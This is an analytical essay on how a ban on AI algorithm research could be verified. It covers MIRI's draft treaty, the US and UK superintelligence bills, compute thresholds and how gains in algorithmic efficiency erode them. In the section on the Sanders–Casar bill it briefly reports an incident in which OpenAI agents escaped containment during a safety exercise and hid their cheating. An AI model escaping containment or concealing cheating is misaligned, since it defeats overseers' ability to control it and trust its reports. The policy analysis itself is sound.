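# Verifying a ban on research into better AI algorithms

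## What is a ban on AI research, and who has proposed one?

A ban on AI research forbids people, and the AI systems working for them, from looking for methods that would make AI more capable. The idea comes from proposals to stop the development of superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Some of these proposals cover only finished systems or the computer chips used to train them. Others also limit research, and anyone who proposes this has to explain how to verify that the research has stopped.

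People who want a halt argue that advanced AI is dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Scher, Abecassis and their two co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that advocates a halt. They are more pessimistic than the survey respondents. They think that nobody knows how to give an AI that capable human values, and that AI developers are not on track to find out before somebody builds one. Their draft treaty covers research as well as chips.

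### Compute, data and algorithms

AI progress depends mainly on three inputs: compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the arithmetic that chips perform, which engineers count in single operations, or FLOP. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (a 4 followed by 24 zeros). Data is the text, code, images and other examples the model learns from. Algorithms are the methods: the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts its internal numbers during training, and the later steps that turn a predictor of text into a useful assistant.

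Most of the research at issue here is a search for better algorithms. Somebody has an idea, writes the code, trains a small model with and without the change, and compares the two. If the idea works, a developer can reach the same ability with less compute, or get more ability from the same chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, concludes that a durable halt has to address all three inputs, because a limit on compute alone would let progress continue through the other two. (Scher and colleagues describe the gains from better algorithms and data as rapid.)

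### Two kinds of halt

A blanket ban forbids advancing AI as soon as the ban takes effect and lasts until agreed conditions for lifting it are met. A capability-triggered halt allows development to continue until a system shows a specified dangerous ability, such as designing a biological weapon.

AI companies have made promises that resemble a capability trigger. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites promises from three of them. If the technology advanced faster than the company's safeguards, Meta would "stop development", OpenAI would "halt further development", and Anthropic, in a 2023 promise, would pause scaling or delay new models. Sanders, who was promoting a bill at the time, criticized all three for not taking meaningful steps to keep these promises.

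A capability trigger is attractive because it imposes little burden until the danger appears. But it depends on tests that catch the dangerous ability in time, and by then the model exists and somebody could steal or copy it. Scher and colleagues would rather stop early because, they argue, nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model. Inspectors enforcing a capability trigger would test models, while inspectors enforcing a blanket ban would have the much harder job of establishing that certain work is not going on anywhere.

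### Verification between rivals

Verification means methods that give one party justified confidence that another is keeping the rules. Scher uses the word somewhat more broadly than usual, to include measures that prevent violations as well as those that detect them.

Most frontier AI development happens in the United States and China, and neither would take the other's word that it had stopped. Each would fear that the other had a secret project, which would give it a reason to start its own. Older treaties offer some tools for verification. One is national technical means, a state's own intelligence tools, such as satellites and signals interception. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START authorized both sides to use them and forbade either to interfere. Another is the challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another party's request. Any member of the Chemical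 Weapons Convention can demand one, and the inspected state has no right to refuse, though Scher notes that no member has yet demanded one.

None of this produces certainty, and states that sign arms treaties do not expect it to. They need good reason to think they would learn of a significant violation in time to respond.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft agreement that MIRI published in November 2025 would have the United States and China lead a coalition of states. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would govern the agreement and could admit other countries, while a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks. The draft aims for nearly every country to join eventually. It estimates that an American pause alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US–China pact without enforcement elsewhere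 would probably last a couple of years before the next competitor caught up. States that join could get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that refuse could face sanctions, export controls and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects.

Scher describes the agreement as resting on two pillars, chip controls and research restrictions, and holds that neither would be enough without the other.

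The chip controls depend on how much compute a training run uses. The draft prohibits any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need the coalition's approval and are monitored, and runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. The ceiling is low even by the standards of 2025. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit, and training gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, took about five times the limit. Nobody could train new models on that scale, but people could keep using existing ones.

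To keep big training runs from happening out of sight, the draft allows more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place only inside monitored facilities. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip; sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and a real run might get half of that. At that rate, sixteen of them would pass the lower line of 10²² FLOP in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach the upper line of 10²⁴. So the limit on unmonitored clusters makes the upper line very slow to reach, but does not physically stop someone from crossing the lower one without approval.

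Inside the monitored facilities, inspectors would first determine whether the chips are training new models or only running existing ones (inference). This would probably require continuous physical access at first. The hope is that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later replace some of the visits.

The research restrictions cover work that advances AI toward superintelligence and work that would make the agreement harder to verify. Scher's example of the second kind is decentralized training, which spreads one training run over machines in different places. Some restricted research could continue under monitoring (controlled research), and some would be banned entirely (prohibited research). A company like OpenAI could keep serving its existing models but would have to stop researching frontier capabilities. The draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods,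 to check compliance.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean forgoing benefits from more capable AI and giving up the American lead. Inspections could leak sensitive information, and the agreement would open some pathways to authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course would. They also concede that the political will does not exist. They believed the plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it at the time of writing, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it, which is a greater concern now that a year has passed.

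### Why research is harder to check than chips

AI chips are expensive and specialized, and only a handful of companies make the most advanced ones. Frontier training takes thousands of them, which draw enough electricity for outsiders to notice. An inspector can count the chips and compare the count with sales records. An algorithm can be kept in a page of notes or in somebody's memory, it is easy to copy, and testing it takes relatively few chips. Scher points out that chips and data centers are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint. A limit on chips is also a number, so two governments that distrust each other can agree on what would breach it. With research, the inspector has to judge what a piece of work is for, and the same person could do both permitted and prohibited work at the same desk.

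### The October 2025 statement

Scher and colleagues offer their draft as one way to carry out a much shorter statement, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including researchers and public figures.

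The statement proposes a blanket ban, with conditions for lifting it, but defines the ban by the system that nobody may build. It sets no thresholds and lists no forbidden work. Signatories could disagree about whether "development" includes all the research that leads up to superintelligence or only the final construction.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that lawmakers in two countries had taken up the cause by September 2026. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. A system would count as superintelligence if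 it outperformed people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or if it could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. Developers would also have to pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

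These provisions apply to systems. The threshold for the pause is ten times higher than MIRI's ceiling, so DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B both fall below it. A team that found a much better training method through experiments of 10²³ operations would apparently break no rule that Stan describes. Two other provisions, both described in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), come closest to covering research. The first would require firms to submit plans to the department before development begins. The second is a capability trigger in what is otherwise a blanket ban. It would prohibit systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction, or to modify their own functions. An AI that rewrites itself is doing a kind of AI research, but the ban would still apply to the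 system with that ability.

The precursor list is also the part of the bill most open to attack. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. This seems right about deception. Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders had cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, and that the agents also tried to hide their cheating. The definition of superintelligence seems to have narrowed before the bill came out. The early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, while Stan's account of the introduced text mentions only systems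 that surpass it.

The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it, but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI the same week. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants a verifiable deal with China, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban, preferring "a more measured approach". If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

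### The Sobel bill

The British bill goes further into research. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on September 8, 2026. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it with help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The text ControlAI published, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence by the threat it poses rather than by comparison with human ability. The term covers any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can displace, get around or disable the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

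The bill also regulates what it calls precursors. Compute is a "precursor resource", and suppliers that the Home Secretary designates would have to record who gets it and, as far as they know, for what purpose. "Precursor skills" are dangerous abilities of AI systems: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. A "precursor accelerant" is a scientific or technical goal that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The bill requires the Home Secretary to specify one such goal, automated AI research and development, in which AI systems with material autonomy do a substantial part of the work of improving AI.

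Intentionally pursuing that goal would be a crime punishable by up to life in prison. The same maximum would apply to work designed to materially improve a precursor skill, even if that work was secondary to research for other purposes. The leading companies are already trying to automate their own researchers' labor, as Scher notes, so the accelerant offense would cover a central part of their current plans.

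Whether the bill covers research by humans is less certain. Someone who works out a more efficient training method by hand appears not to commit the accelerant offense. But the bill also punishes recklessness, and it presumes a substantial risk whenever a person's activities have materially improved a listed skill. A better general training method is likely to make a model better at hacking along with everything else. The amount of ordinary algorithmic research the law would cover therefore depends on which precautions the Home Secretary prescribes and what a court accepts as due consideration of the risk.

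Inspectors could enter business premises, copy records, and test AI systems without letting the company record the test. The bill calls these visits challenge inspections, although the government would be checking people on its own territory, not a rival state.

The bill is unlikely to become law. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely pass, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government will not back the bill but is exploring narrower measures against national security risks. If the bill passed, its offenses would cover only activities in the United Kingdom. It would also oblige the Home Secretary to seek an international treaty with verification and inspection strong enough to give "a reasonable degree of assurance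 of compliance", but it leaves the verification and inspection methods to the negotiators.

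## Why would a limit on computing power not be enough?

As algorithms improve, developers can train stronger models each year under the same compute limit, and a hidden project needs fewer chips to reach a given level of capability. How serious this is depends on how fast algorithms improve and whether they would keep improving once nobody could scale up compute.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

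The simplest model is

capability = A × T

where T is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define A as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches that level with a third of the operations, A has tripled. It is convenient to set A to 1 for some reference year. "Capability" then means effective compute: the number of operations a developer would have needed with that year's methods. (This is not a test score, and nobody has a reliable formula for turning one into the other.) A run of 10²⁴ FLOP with A at 3 is as good as a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old methods. A cap on T leaves A alone, so under this model capability keeps growing exactly as fast as A does.

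To estimate A, researchers pick a level of performance and compare how much compute successive generations of models needed to reach it. For language models, performance is usually measured by pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 50% gives 0.69, and 25% gives 1.39. The pretraining loss is the average over all the words in the test text, so lower is better.

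In the best-known estimate, published in 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues analyzed hundreds of published language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance had been falling about threefold a year. They credited the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with about a sevenfold gain in efficiency, or a little under two years of progress at that rate.

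Later work has questioned both numbers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites Ho's paper for a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or closer to 2.5-fold a year, and for a 60-fold gain from the transformer rather than a sevenfold one. It also reports an objection by Parker Whitfill that compute budgets and efficiency rose together over those years, so a statistical model can attribute the effect of one to the other. Correcting for this might cut the total gain by a factor of ten and the yearly rate to about 2-fold.

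The International AI Safety Report 2026 gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year for the growth of algorithmic efficiency, which becomes a very wide range as it compounds. These estimates rest largely on what companies publish, and Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the leading companies among the biggest unknowns in the field.

### How a threshold shrinks

By MIRI's figures, the sixteen H100s that its draft allows outside monitored facilities need about two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, and 7.3 days to reach 10²², below which a run needs no approval. (These figures match the chips' full rated speed, about twice what a real run might get.)

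Now suppose that A triples every year. After four years it has grown by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81. A model that once took 10²⁴ operations then takes 10²⁴ ÷ 81, or about 1.2 × 10²² operations, and the same sixteen chips finish in roughly nine days instead of two years. The rate matters a great deal:

| Yearly growth in A | Compute needed after four years | Time on sixteen H100s | Years until 10²⁴ shrinks to 10²² |
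|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6.3 × 10²² FLOP | 46 days | 6.6 |
| 3× | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 9 days | 4.2 |
| 6× | 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 14 hours | 2.6 |

If algorithms become 3× more efficient each year, a model that at first needs the largest legal training run could, in a little over four years, be trained in a run that nobody has to report. The coalition could lower its limits to keep up, but not for long. To make training the same model take two years again, it would have to cut the allowance from sixteen H100s to about a fifth of one, roughly equivalent to a high-end gaming graphics card.

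Developers who obey the rules also benefit from better methods. A monitored run at the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what would have taken 8 × 10²⁵ operations with the methods of four years earlier. That is about twenty times the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1.

By this arithmetic, a fixed limit loses its safety margin within a few years if the gains are available to people who train at that scale. This does not necessarily mean that the resulting models would be dangerous. Developers passed the 10²⁴ level before 2026, and the models they built were not superintelligent.

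### Do the gains depend on scale?

The example assumes that a better method saves the same share of compute in small and large runs, but Gundlach and colleagues have evidence that the most important methods do not.

"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" tested small transformers by changing one component at a time: the activation function, the way the network keeps track of word order, the normalization, the learning-rate schedule or the optimizer. For each change, it measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, but the measured gain was 7.9. Even with an allowance for improvements taken from the literature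 and not tested, the paper could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, compared with the 22,000-fold gain in Ho's estimate.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) up to about 20 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. The transformers' advantage grew with model size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend holds up to the amounts of compute used in 2017, the transformer's advantage at that scale was about 77-fold. Most other improvements showed no such pattern. A transformer without four of the refinements made since 2017 improved with scale at nearly the same rate as one that had them.

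Gundlach and colleagues identify one other improvement that depends on scale, a better way to divide a computing budget between a bigger network and more data. An influential 2020 analysis favored bigger networks. A 2022 analysis, known as Chinchilla after the model it introduced, found that network and data should grow in proportion. Following the 2020 analysis wastes little computing power in small runs and more in large ones, though the loss is less than tenfold over much of the range that developers use.

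Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 2023 compute budgets and estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The switch to transformers accounts for 352-fold of this and the Chinchilla rebalancing for 3.7-fold. Together they make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Compute budgets for notable models were growing about fourfold a year in this period, so much of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries may have been two discoveries whose benefits grew with those budgets. If so, a compute cap would also slow algorithmic progress, without any need to inspect research.

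I would not want to bet a treaty on that; the experiments are tiny.

The largest network had 29 million parameters, while frontier models have hundreds of billions or more, so the 352-fold figure is an extrapolation far beyond the data. The reconstructed total is also six or seven times smaller than Ho's. The reconstruction stops in 2023 and covers only pretraining.

"Small scale" also means something different in these experiments than in MIRI's draft. The experiments' trend lines start at 10¹⁶ operations, and even the draft's lower threshold, 10²², is a million times higher. Transformers would still have a large advantage at that threshold. A cap can't make people forget methods they already know, so the dispute is about methods they haven't found yet.

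### A model in which the cap is enough

One can put the dependence on scale into a formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T, which are scaled to be equal when the methods are exactly as advanced as the computing budget can make use of. Suppose a cap holds T at 10. As A rises from 2 to 5 to 10, capability rises from 20 to 50 to 100, just as it does under A × T. If A then rises to 20, capability stays at 100, whereas A × T would give 200. Under this model, a compute cap eventually stops progress by itself, and restricting research as well seems to add nothing.

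Research that has no effect while the cap holds still adds capability if someone breaks it. Suppose research has raised A to 20 and someone secretly doubles T from 10 to 20. Capability jumps from 100 to 400. If research had stopped with A at 10, the same violation would have raised capability only to 200. Research during the halt therefore increases the reward for cheating, and it makes the rise in capability more abrupt when the halt ends.

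The evidence that past gains depended on scale comes from a period when companies were scaling up, which may explain it. A company that expects a much larger computing budget next year looks for methods that work well in large runs, and has little reason to pursue one that helps only small runs. A cap would reverse this incentive, and researchers might find ways to save computing power that nobody has looked for.

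Some people already look for better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year at a fixed and very modest level of performance. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a set loss as fast as possible, shows where such gains come from. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds that almost all of the contest's algorithmic gains come from reducing the number of operations, not from using the chips faster.

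The 700-fold figure is hard to reconcile with a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale over eleven years, though the two periods only partly overlap. Contestants also tune everything to a single target, and some of their tricks may be useless for anything else.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) uses an example with invented numbers to examine how much scale-dependence distorts the yearly figures. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and better methods in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the company records a gain of about 3.3-fold. At 10²⁵ operations, the new methods would have matched only what the old ones could do with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a 2.5-fold gain. Most of the gain therefore remains without the increase in scale,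 and Davidson guesses that the distortion is small in practice too.

The yearly rate of algorithmic progress matters more the longer a cap lasts. Over four years, a 3.3-fold yearly gain compounds to about 120-fold, while a 2.5-fold gain compounds to only 39-fold. Davidson (2026) allows in *Updates from METR report* that progress might be much slower if training compute could not grow, because some new methods emerge only at new scales.

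A cap seems most likely to slow algorithmic progress without stopping it. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, the bottom of the range, within seven years a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²².

### The fall in loss since early 2026

These estimates mostly describe the years before AI systems did much AI research themselves. Newer data suggest the rate may have gone up. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he wants developers to compare their models by this measure and use it to inform shared safety standards. One proposal is to limit loss itself.

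In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5. All were tested on held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of code used to rise by about 2% a year, in relative terms, and now rises by about 17%. Under ordinary scaling laws each further drop in loss takes more compute than the last, so one would not expect steady growth in budgets to produce a speed-up.

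One explanation is that AI now speeds up the search for better methods. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports separate evidence from METR, which estimates that the pace of AI research progress at Anthropic had doubled by October, probably because the company uses AI. The plausible range is from 30% faster to three times as fast. If algorithmic progress doubled its pace from 3× a year, A would grow 9× a year, and the four years in the worked example would become two.

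Cunningham and colleagues calculate that such a speed-up would reinforce itself, even with no additional people or compute, if each one-point rise on a standard index of AI capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the recent gain has been around 9% per point, and think it has been increasing.

A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and then used its much larger computing capacity. gw presents this as the hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, without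 claiming to know that it is true. It fits the pattern that Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, where loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved hugely with GPT-6.2.

If gw is right, the steep line is partly a one-time correction, and extending it into the future would be a mistake. But it would still be a reason to doubt that capping compute is enough if research stays unrestricted, because methods would have accumulated while training runs stayed small, then produced their gains together when a company scaled up.

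The break could also be partly an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed the way it splits text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, that the chart may not correct for this, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from the measurement, and objects that recent models train more heavily on code, which is what the test consists of. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested 19 models that anyone can download and got much the same results with code, web text and a mixture of other data. That weakens the objection about code, though Ivanov did not test OpenAI's models.

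A more basic problem with the chart is that it plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see it plotted against training operations. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the recent fall in loss came from better algorithms and how much from bigger training runs. A compute cap would have prevented the fall due to bigger runs, but perhaps none of the fall due to better algorithms.

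### Progress that loss does not capture

Pretraining loss also does not reflect what a model learns after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki, stresses that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

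AI capabilities can improve even when pretraining loss barely changes. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch's capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's pretraining loss was barely changing at the time. The 19 models Ivanov studied, released between January 2025 and July 2026, give a rough estimate of how much progress pretraining loss does not capture. Among models with the same loss, scores on Epoch's index still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the rate for the best downloadable models.

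Estimates of A based only on pretraining therefore probably understate how fast methods improve. The size of the underestimate is unclear because reinforcement learning also uses compute. Some of those 6.9 points a year came from better methods and some from longer training, which a cap on all training operations would limit.

### Sudden breakthroughs

A coalition could plan for steady progress in algorithms, even fast progress, by tightening its limits on a schedule, but it could not plan for a sudden jump. If somebody found a method that made training a hundred times as efficient, a run that had needed 10²⁴ operations would need only 10²², and sixteen H100s could do in a week what used to take them two years.

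Sudden large gains happen at small scale. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun had cut the record training time from 214 seconds to 39.9, mostly in steps of a few percent or less. In October 2026, Brunborg cut it to 6.7 seconds with a single idea, giving the model hints based on short sequences of text (*N-gram hinted language modeling*, 2026). This sixfold gain was larger than all the earlier ones since 2025 combined. The idea may well help a large model much less, because a large model can memorize many such sequences itself.

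The record at the frontier is more reassuring. Gundlach and colleagues count the transformer as the largest single advance, and their evidence suggests that its advantage was modest in small runs and grew with budgets. A coalition that controlled compute would have had years to notice it. But the past may be a poor guide now that AI systems make discoveries. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. Kahn also reports that, after a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, researchers worried that a system capable of this could probably also find substantial improvements in how to design and train AI.

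The hardest case for a compute limit is AI that takes little compute to train. Human learning suggests that such AI is possible. A teenager has heard something like 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions. Nobody has yet built a system that learns from so little and rivals the leading models, and there may be no practical way to do it on existing chips. If there is a way, training could stay below any threshold that still let people own ordinary computers, and preventing it would require keeping anyone from finding the method. The experiments needed to find it might not take many chips either.

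## What research would be forbidden?

A method that made powerful AI cheap to train could come from almost any branch of AI research, so a ban on looking for one has to describe work whose results nobody knows yet. People at MIRI have twice tried to write such a description. The first attempt, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The second is the draft agreement of November 2025. Both restrict research in Article VIII, but they would forbid noticeably different things.

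### Article VIII of the November draft

The opening paragraph limits the article to research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification, whether it involves machine learning or any other approach to AI. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modeling or robots for particular tasks, stays legal as long as it does not advance general cognitive abilities.

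Clause (a) covers better ways of training general-purpose AI if they would "significantly" increase capability toward superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computing power needed, but it sets no numerical threshold for either. Most algorithmic progress would fall under this clause, if the ban covers it at all.

Clause (b) covers decentralized training methods that would let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to get around the compute thresholds. The chip controls assume that a large training run needs many chips in one place, and these methods would make that assumption false.

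Clauses (c) and (d) cover advances in making AI chips or their components, as well as designs for faster or more efficient chips. Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring chips is feasible largely because so few companies can make them, and that a data center with more efficient chips would be easier to hide because it would draw less power. Factories could keep producing existing designs, but Nvidia's work on its next generation of AI chips would probably be restricted research, because each generation is meant to be faster or more efficient than the last.

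A Research Controls division within the coalition's technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled (legal under monitoring) or prohibited. Governments would have to let the division review controlled research. The draft gives no criterion for choosing between the two categories, so Nvidia's engineers could not tell from the text whether their work would be monitored or banned.

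Governments also could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research, provide controlled tools or chips for it, or help people collaborate on it. The list is long because a project can span several countries. A company in one country might employ someone in a second country who operates chips in a third, and the drafters want all three governments to be responsible.

The Research Controls division would also answer researchers' questions about the boundaries and revise the boundaries as AI changes. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could move a boundary immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto on the Council, so either could keep the ban from expanding to a technique in which it was ahead.

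The drafters' notes on the article are stricter than the article. According to the notes, the prohibition would need to cover *all* research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, including research into better algorithms for running models. That would include a method that saves 5% of the computing power, though few people would call that saving dramatic.

### The version published with the book

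Article VIII of the book's treaty is closer to those notes. It restricts any improvement, however small, to the "methods used to create frontier models" that would make models more capable or make it more efficient to develop, deploy or use AI. Article II defines these methods to include network architectures, optimizers, training algorithms, and ways of selecting or generating data. The definition excludes techniques that do not change a trained model's parameters, such as better prompts. The November draft keeps this definition, but its Article VIII no longer uses the defined phrase.

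The book's treaty also restricts all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning, whether or not they seem promising. The November draft restricts such research only if it would materially advance progress toward superintelligence or undermine verification. Its notes mention brain-inspired AI and the older approach of programming explicit rules as fields that might need restricting later.

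The book's wording on decentralized training covers all "distributed" methods. Read literally, it includes the ordinary techniques for dividing a training run among chips in one building. It also covers training methods optimized for consumer hardware, and it contains no exemption for specific applications.

The bodies that could change which research is restricted also differ. Under the book's treaty, a simple majority of a fifteen-member Executive Council could do so. The council includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and other countries could outvote both the United States and China. This makes the restrictions easier to update, but it's hard to imagine either government agreeing to it.

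### Five invented papers

The author invented the five papers below to show how the two texts work in practice. The verdicts are the author's reading of the wording, not rulings by anyone at MIRI.

| Invented paper | Book's treaty | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| An optimizer that trains language models with 15% less compute | Restricted | Probably allowed, but restricted according to the notes |
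| A compression method that lets a trained model run in a quarter of the memory | Restricted if it changes the model's parameters | Unclear |
| An interpretability study of how a network learns to repeat patterns | Unclear | Unclear |
| A protein model with a new way of handling long sequences | Probably restricted | Allowed, unless the new part also helps general-purpose AI |
| A proof that an unfamiliar learning rule needs very few examples | Depends on whether it is machine learning | Unclear |

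An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training. The book's treaty lists optimizers by name and forbids any gain in their efficiency. A 15% saving in compute is probably not "dramatic" enough to be forbidden under the November draft. But seven such savings, if they combine fully, reduce the compute needed to 0.85⁷, or 32%, of the original amount. MIRI's drafters expect this threefold gain from a whole year of algorithmic progress, and they want to prevent it. Real improvements often overlap, so it might take more than seven, but a rule that allows small improvements could still miss much of the progress it is meant to stop.

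The compression method might round each parameter from 16 bits to 4. Rounding changes the parameters, so the book's treaty would restrict it. Another method might compress only the temporary memory that the model uses while it writes. The treaty would allow that method because it leaves the parameters unchanged, though both methods make AI cheaper to run. Clause (a) of the November draft is about training, so the draft seems to restrict neither method. But either method would let people do more AI work on sixteen unmonitored chips, which arguably undermines verification. Either would also save compute in reinforcement learning, where a model generates many attempts at each problem.

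Interpretability research tries to identify which computations inside a network produce its behavior. Suppose a study identifies a mechanism that a language model uses to repeat patterns from earlier in a text, and shows when in training it forms. The study itself doesn't improve any model, but a month later somebody else might use it to design a training method that makes the mechanism form sooner. Neither text settles whether a study is restricted because of what other people may do with it. Scher concedes that the downstream effects of research are inherently difficult to predict.

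Either text would allow the protein model if its developers used only existing methods. The new component for long sequences is harder to classify, because processing long documents poses a similar problem for a network. Inspectors could test whether the component helps general-purpose AI by putting it into a language model and measuring the result. But that is an experiment in improving language models, and if it succeeded, the inspectors would have made the discovery that the ban was supposed to prevent.

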